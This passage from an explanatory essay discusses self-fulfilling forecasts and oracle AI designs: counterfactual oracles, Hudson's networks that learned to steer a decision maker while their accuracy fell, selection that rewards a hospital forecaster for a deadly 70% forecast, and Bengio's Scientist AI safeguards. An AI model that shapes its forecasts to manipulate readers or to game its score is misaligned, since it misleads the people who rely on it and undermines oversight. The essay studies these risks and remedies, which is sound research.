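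Unlike the 1954 proofs, this one doesn't need people to react smoothly to the forecast. In the crude Covid model, where no single forecast is self-consistent, the oracle would report the set containing 0 and 1, which is correct but not much help to policy makers.

### Why the basic rule misses the good outcomes

For the start-up, Heitzig found by computer that the basic rule gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. This set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The procedure starts at 0.4, and between 0.1 and 0.8 the chance of success is always lower than the number announced. A founder who acts on values between 0.1 and 0.4 therefore produces a chance no higher than 0.4, and the pull of the baseline can't raise it above 0.4 either, so the procedure can never reach the better outcomes.

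Heitzig offers a variant that treats all the self-consistent forecasts alike. It starts with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in the set along with the baseline, then proceeds as before. For example, acting on 0.4 and 0.9 together would give a chance of 0.55, and acting on 0.8 and 0.9 would give 0.83. Later rounds fill the gaps, and the answer is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

Neither rule leaves the oracle anything to select, and both pass the rewording test, since a question about the chance of failure would produce the mirror image of the same set. But under the basic rule, the baseline still determines which basin counts. A baseline of 0.79 would have put every value in the answer between 0.10 and 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 would have put them all between 0.81 and 0.90. The founder would have received very different news about nearly the same start-up. The even-handed rule avoids this by giving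 a wider and vaguer answer.

Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision", between saying as little as possible and treating every self-consistent forecast equally. He leaves open which is better. People have to make this decision, and it affects the founder's chance of success. By his formula, that chance is 22% if the founder takes in the full spread of the basic answer and 41% if the founder takes in the full spread of the even-handed one. An investor who had bet against the company would have a reason to recommend the basic rule.

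The even-handed answer also leaves the choice of future to the founder and her investors. The founder learns from it that 0.9 is possible, and if she and her investors all settle on 0.9, it will come true. Nobody minds if they have preferences about their own company's future.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

A different remedy is to ask a question that has only one correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual" oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Since only hidden answers can be rewarded, the oracle does best by always giving the answer that would be right if nobody read it. A hidden answer can't affect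 the outcome, so the reaction function is flat and only one forecast is correct.

One experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With the prediction hidden, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published predictions. For example, it would predict 6 for a company that made 6 with the prediction hidden, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5.

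If we treat a hidden answer like a refusal to answer, the counterfactual oracle would give the founder a forecast of 0.4, and her chance would then drop to 0.31. This illustrates Heitzig's objection that such an answer describes a world its reader isn't in.

He is right that the answer is a poor forecast of what happens next, but Armstrong and O'Rourke say plainly that the oracle describes a world in which nobody saw its prediction. Their main concern is an oracle that manipulates its readers, and a forecast that is nine points off may be acceptable if it prevents that. Some people would even prefer a forecast that leaves out its own effect. An investor deciding whether the company is sound, for instance, may want to know how it would do without the publicity.

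In practice, people who can't read one oracle's answer may look for another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been hidden, because the first might have predicted a world in which people read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem between companies. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. If each keeps adjusting to the other, they can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. There may again be several such forecasts, and neither company has decided which one the oracles will reach.

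The two remedies are closer than Heitzig's objection suggests, because his method starts from the baseline, which is the answer to a question about a world without the forecast. He also proves that if the oracle has to report an unbroken range, the range runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach, when three conditions hold. The conditions are that a higher announcement never lowers the chance, that small changes in the announcement never make the chance jump, and that announcing a range never produces a chance outside those its individual values would produce. The start-up doesn't meet the last condition, but its unbroken range is still 0.10 to 0.40.

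An oracle that always published an answer would never have its baseline tested. Near 0.8, a shift of two points in the baseline could move the report from one basin to the other. Hiding a few answers at random, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, would provide outcomes to check the baseline against, but it wouldn't check the oracle's estimates of how people would react to the sets it never announces.

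## Can training turn settling into steering?

A newspaper that revises its forecast of a bank run treats the chance of a run as fixed at each step, so it never considers which futures are easier to predict. But somebody has to choose the newspaper's forecasting program and its settings. If they choose by how accurate the published forecasts turn out to be, the forecasts' effect on whether a run happens can influence that choice, even though each revision ignores it.

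### A search that ends where the maximiser does

Suppose the newspaper whose readers react according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p has a program that can add a fixed adjustment b to f(p) at every revision. Nobody knows the best value of b. A publisher with many such newspapers gives each a slightly different b. At the end of every year, it copies the values from the best-scoring newspapers to the worst-scoring ones, with small random changes.

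With adjustment b, revision settles on a forecast of 0.4 + 2b, and the chance of a run is 0.4 + b. The forecast is wrong by b, for which the quadratic rule subtracts 2b². It subtracts another 0.48 + 0.4b − 2b² for uncertainty. The squared terms cancel, leaving an expected score of 0.52 − 0.4b, so a lower adjustment gives a better score. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the papers sealed their forecasts until the week was over and the chance of a run was 0.3 whatever they wrote.

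| Adjustment b | Published forecast | Chance of a run | Score if published | Score if sealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.575 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Over the years the adjustments drift down to −0.2, where every paper forecasts zero, as a score maximiser would for these readers. Yet each program still revises as before, and none calculates how its influence affects its score. If the forecasts were sealed, the same search would keep the adjustment at zero.

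The drift can be slow. Papers with adjustments of 0 and −0.05 differ by only 0.02 in expected score, far less than the effect of luck on any single forecast. If the questions are independent, each paper needs about 1,800 forecasts before the expected difference is twice the typical error due to chance. No local newspaper forecasts that many bank runs, but an AI system could easily answer that many questions.

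The finished programs contain nothing that ranks one future above another. Under the test of Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The programs and the publisher's search would probably also count as an agent together, because the search would have led to a different adjustment if the readers had been different.

### Four routes to steering

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, asks how a model could come to exploit its influence if nobody deliberately trains it through the effects of its forecasts, and gives four answers:

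- The model searches for the forecast with the best expected score, because someone designed it to or because it learned to in training.
- Something other than step-by-step training selects among models.
- The model learns from past events, which it couldn't affect, and then carries a habit over to events that it can.
- Developers produce powerful models by some method that doesn't work through small corrections at all.

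The publisher's search is a form of selection. Engineers use a similar procedure called population-based training, in which many copies of a model train side by side and the more successful ones replace the others. Hudson's source for this danger is a 2020 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike on hidden incentives for a system to change its own inputs. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choosing among them is the same kind of selection if the developers compare them on live forecasts.

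Economic competition is another form of selection, and no developer has to set it up. Customers move to the forecaster with the best record. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy seems to count in a predictor's favor even if nobody can explain its success. A company whose forecasts come true because people act on them would gain customers just as a company with better foresight would.

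Selection can do more harm than a failure to settle. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for this group is self-consistent, so retraining keeps moving the forecast across the threshold. If each retraining fully revises the forecast, it alternates between 90% and 20%, and every other round of patients gets the extra care.

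If the hospital instead kept whichever model had the best record, it would end up with one that forecasts exactly 70%. These patients would then not get the extra care, and 90% of them would die. The forecast would be 20 percentage points too low. Its expected quadratic score would still be 0.74, while any higher forecast would score below 0.18.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) moves the competition inside a single machine, which learns to predict anything by correcting itself after errors. An economist in the story compares the learning process to a prediction market, where traders profit from foreseeing what others missed and so also have a reason to cause surprises. If strategies inside the machine compete in this way, one that can make its own forecasts come true will gain influence over the machine's answers.

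A mathematician in the story points out that each correction only moves the machine's output closer to what happened. Such a machine could cycle between forecasts, as the traffic service does, and never reach a self-fulfilling one. Demski didn't commit to any character's view. The mathematician's description fits a single update, while the economist's fits a contest between whole strategies. Both can be true of the same system, as the publisher's newspapers show.

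Maxwell replied that the machine would probably not treat itself as special. Its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic with a good record, but only as one more object. He called such a predictor "dualist" and thought it would need special code, an "ego", to identify that device with itself. He also argued that a predictor can't take its answer into account while working it out, because it doesn't yet have the answer. Similarly, a neuroscientist doesn't learn how brains work just by having one.

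The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A network that predicts its own behaviour needs information about how it makes predictions, and the machinery that makes them already contains that information. Reusing this machinery would be simpler than storing the information twice, and Hubinger thought this sharing would amount to an ego. Maxwell answered that someone can use what they know about staplers to understand a new one without thinking that all staplers are the same object, but the two did not reach agreement.

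Demski added that a predictor could learn to guess its own answers fairly well if they were regular enough. But if it began to adjust its answers to those guesses, the answers might change too quickly for it to keep up.

Whether the machine has an ego matters for steering by calculation but not for selection, because the publisher's newspapers ended at zero without any model of themselves. Lukas Finnveden similarly told Maxwell that training would discard models whose predictions failed and keep any that happened to find self-consistent predictions, whatever those models represented about themselves. Maxwell replied that this could happen only if the failures were in the data used to grade the model. Finnveden accepted that a model probably wouldn't learn such behaviour if it trained only on data it couldn't affect and then stayed fixed. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which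 data are used to grade the model.

### What a model could learn from settled questions

Training on past events removes the reward for influence, but a model could still learn a habit that has different effects later. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on questions whose answers are already known, rewarding it with the quadratic score. Reinforcement learning often rewards a system for changing the world, but here the model's answers can't change the outcomes it is scored on.

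The network might learn to report its estimate of the probability, or it might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score. Because the score is strictly proper, both methods give the same answers in training and receive the same rewards. They give different answers when the forecast can influence its readers. With the publisher's readers, a model that could predict their reactions would settle on 0.4 if it had learned to report its estimate, but would announce zero if it had learned to search for the best expected score.

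The company can't tell from the training data which habit the model has learned. That depends on which one the model learns more easily, and the argument between Hubinger and Maxwell shows how hard it is to settle such questions by reasoning about simplicity. The company could test the model on a made-up audience before using it, though a capable model might recognise the test.

An inner search could also aim for something unrelated to scores. In the bank-run example with three self-consistent forecasts, a model that favoured runs could forecast 0.9 every time and always be right. Even if training graded the model on live forecasts, there would be no error to correct.

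### Networks that learned to steer

Hudson trained small neural networks to see what they do when influence is rewarded. A simulated decision maker chose among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A network predicted the outcomes of every action, and the decision maker favoured the actions with the best predicted outcomes. The training calculation deliberately included the effect of the predictions on this choice, so the networks could raise their scores by steering the decision maker towards predictable actions.

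They did so. Their accuracy on the chosen actions rose most of all, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the time this fall began. The problem was also self-reinforcing, because the worse a network's prediction for an action became, the more the network gained by preventing anyone from choosing that action and testing the prediction.

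Hudson's remedy is to make two forecasters compete, giving each its own score minus its rival's. If an action has a predictable outcome, both forecasters benefit equally and the benefit cancels. With the quadratic score, for example, the penalty for uncertainty cancels, leaving only the difference between the two forecasters' penalties for error. A forecaster can then gain only by predicting the outcome of whatever action is taken more accurately than its rival.

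In one version, a network competed with a frozen copy of itself. In another, randomly switching off parts of the network during training produced two slightly different predictions, which competed with each other. Both versions improved accuracy across all the actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

A further experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Blocking the part of the calculation that ran through the decision maker's choice reduced the steering, and competition with an identical copy did about as well. Competition between slightly different predictions reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that when two predictions differ, the more accurate forecaster has a reason to want the disputed action taken, because the result would expose the other's mistake. This mild form of the incentive that Demski's economist described helped here,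 but Hudson's proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The same incentive might lead a forecaster with private knowledge to bring about a worse action.

The experiments show that networks steer when training rewards it and that steering can be reduced. They don't show how often steering would arise from selection or from training on past events, because the reward for influence was built in. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can make honest forecasting the best policy whenever the decision maker just wants to take the best action. Developers are therefore unlikely to create an incentive for honest forecasts by accident.

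### Removing the reward for consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to close these routes in their Scientist AI design. Their method, consequence-invariant training, requires that the effects of using a prediction never influence which predictor training produces. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its target is the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign if it started from a broad set of hypotheses and considered every record.

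The records separate facts from people's statements. A blog post claiming that a bank is insolvent is recorded as the fact that its author made that claim at a certain time and place. The predictor then has to work out whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the author wrote it. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will stop the predictor from imitating writers who have goals, since it treats those goals as evidence to explain.

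The predictor treats its own published output differently from ordinary evidence. If a respected newspaper forecasts a 90% chance of a bank run, a reader would normally take that as a sign that the bank is in trouble. But when the newspaper's own program computes what would follow from printing 90%, the number gives it no information about the bank's accounts, which printing can't change. The predictor therefore learns to predict the effects of an intervention that sets its output to a given value. That value may change its predictions about the future but not its estimates of the past.

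Developers may not use anything that happens after publication to correct the predictor, rank candidates or choose a checkpoint in the same training run. They may add it to the records for a later run, as ordinary observations. If the newspaper did this every year, it would be revising its forecast in public and could still settle on 0.1 or 0.9, depending on its first forecast, but it would not be rewarded for reaching either. The rule doesn't cover the market for predictors, however. If companies abandoned designs whose published forecasts did badly and copied those that did well, they would recreate the publisher's search outside the training run.

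### Where the choice goes

Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to publish. It can query the predictor for what would follow each possible announcement and look for the self-consistent ones. If there are several, it must choose by stated criteria, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. In the bank-run example, this would presumably mean publishing 0.1. The code also withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too far above what it would be if nothing were published.

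When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code can publish one that leaves the smallest gap. This fallback isn't always safe. In the intensive care unit example, a forecast of 70% leaves a gap of twenty points and every other forecast leaves a larger one, so the code would publish 70% and patients would not get the extra care. If the hospital also gives no extra care when it has no forecast, publishing 70% is no worse than publishing nothing, so it would pass the safety check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where publishing nothing is itself dangerous need separate analysis.

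The code could publish 71% instead, which would be wrong by 51 points but would cut the death rate to 20%. Somebody would then have openly decided to steer, and others could dispute the decision. Changing the hospital's rule for using forecasts would be a much better solution.

### A test by symmetry

Removing obvious rewards may not remove every hidden one, so Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Under this definition, if future events are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

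In one example, a marker on a line moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could bring the marker to position 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right when the marker is below 5 and a 25% chance when it is above.

Swapping left and right turns a predictor that brings the marker to 5 into one that brings it to −5. Training that treats these two predictors alike can't systematically favour 5. A predictor that is itself symmetric can't head for 5 either. If it forecasts 75% when the marker is at 3, it must forecast 25% at −3, but a predictor heading for 5 would forecast 75% at both.

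The symmetry doesn't rule out a predictor that steers toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Such a predictor forecasts 25% when the marker is to the right of zero and 75% when it is to the left, which keeps the marker near zero as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and say that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries there are. A bank run and a quiet week aren't obviously mirror images, so it's unclear how much the definition would rule out in the newspaper's case.

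### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training gives no reward for causing harm, it might produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the safety check in place, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than an agreed amount over never answering. They group predictors by loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and prove that

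probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among the random networks training might start from. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share at any level. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at each level, and training can make dangerous ones at most a hundred times more common, the probability is at most one in ten thousand. If training could make them a million times more common, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

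At each level of loss, the share of dangerous predictors before training is at most R, and training multiplies that share by at most C. The share after training is therefore at most C × R at each level, and so is the average over all levels. This argument holds at every stage of training, so it also covers predictors that developers stop training early.

The only difficult step is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. C should be small because no training signal singles out this tiny group.

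The figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure's size comes almost entirely from assuming it. Suppose that, at some level of loss, one network in a billion has a single fault that makes it underestimate every harm to users. If that fault is enough to make the network dangerous, R is at least one in a billion, however unlikely 10,000 separate accidents may be.

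The argument also requires that perfectly honest predictions be safe with the check in place. This condition could fail if many small risks, each acceptable alone, add up. The records and starting hypotheses must also not be rigged to produce a harmful target. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors.

### Objections to the design

An inner optimiser, a search process that a network learns during training and that has its own target, might still survive. Bengio and colleagues reply that, to cause harm, it would have to make the predictor depart from honest probabilities in a coordinated way, and that the theorem covers such departures whatever produces them. These departures would also raise the loss, so none would remain at the lowest possible loss.

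This is a good reply to the charge that the theorem ignores inner optimisers, but it doesn't show that such optimisers are rare. An inner optimiser is the sort of single cause that could produce thousands of coordinated mistakes. Harmful patterns must also be rare among predictors that are already very accurate. If accurate networks tend to contain powerful search processes, harmful patterns could be common among them even if they are rare among networks in general. Bengio and colleagues recognise that dangerous predictors must be rare at each level of loss, and that this condition could fail if the loss barely penalises the harmful mistakes.

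No one can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since almost all randomly generated networks predict badly and the search would have to cover the rare ones that predict well. Bengio and colleagues say that the rarity of dangerous predictors is still a conjecture for specific kinds of harm. They offer readers who doubt it a weaker result, that the system becomes safe as its predictions approach the honest ones.

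Another objection is that the design separates predictors from agents too sharply. A useful AI system has to look things up, run experiments and choose what to do next, and a system that only predicted might lose out to competitors that act. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system can be an agent. They want to keep the predicting component free of goals, while the code outside it may search databases or choose actions by criteria that people can inspect. If the system learns which tools to use, it should learn from whether they reduce prediction error on the fixed records, not from their effects on the world.

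That makes the separation less sharp than it first seems, but easier to defend. In the bank-run example, the outside code would print 0.1, and if the readers changed, it would search again for the safest self-consistent forecast. By most of the tests for goals, the newspaper's complete system would count as preferring a sound bank, and an editor could find that preference in the code and change it.
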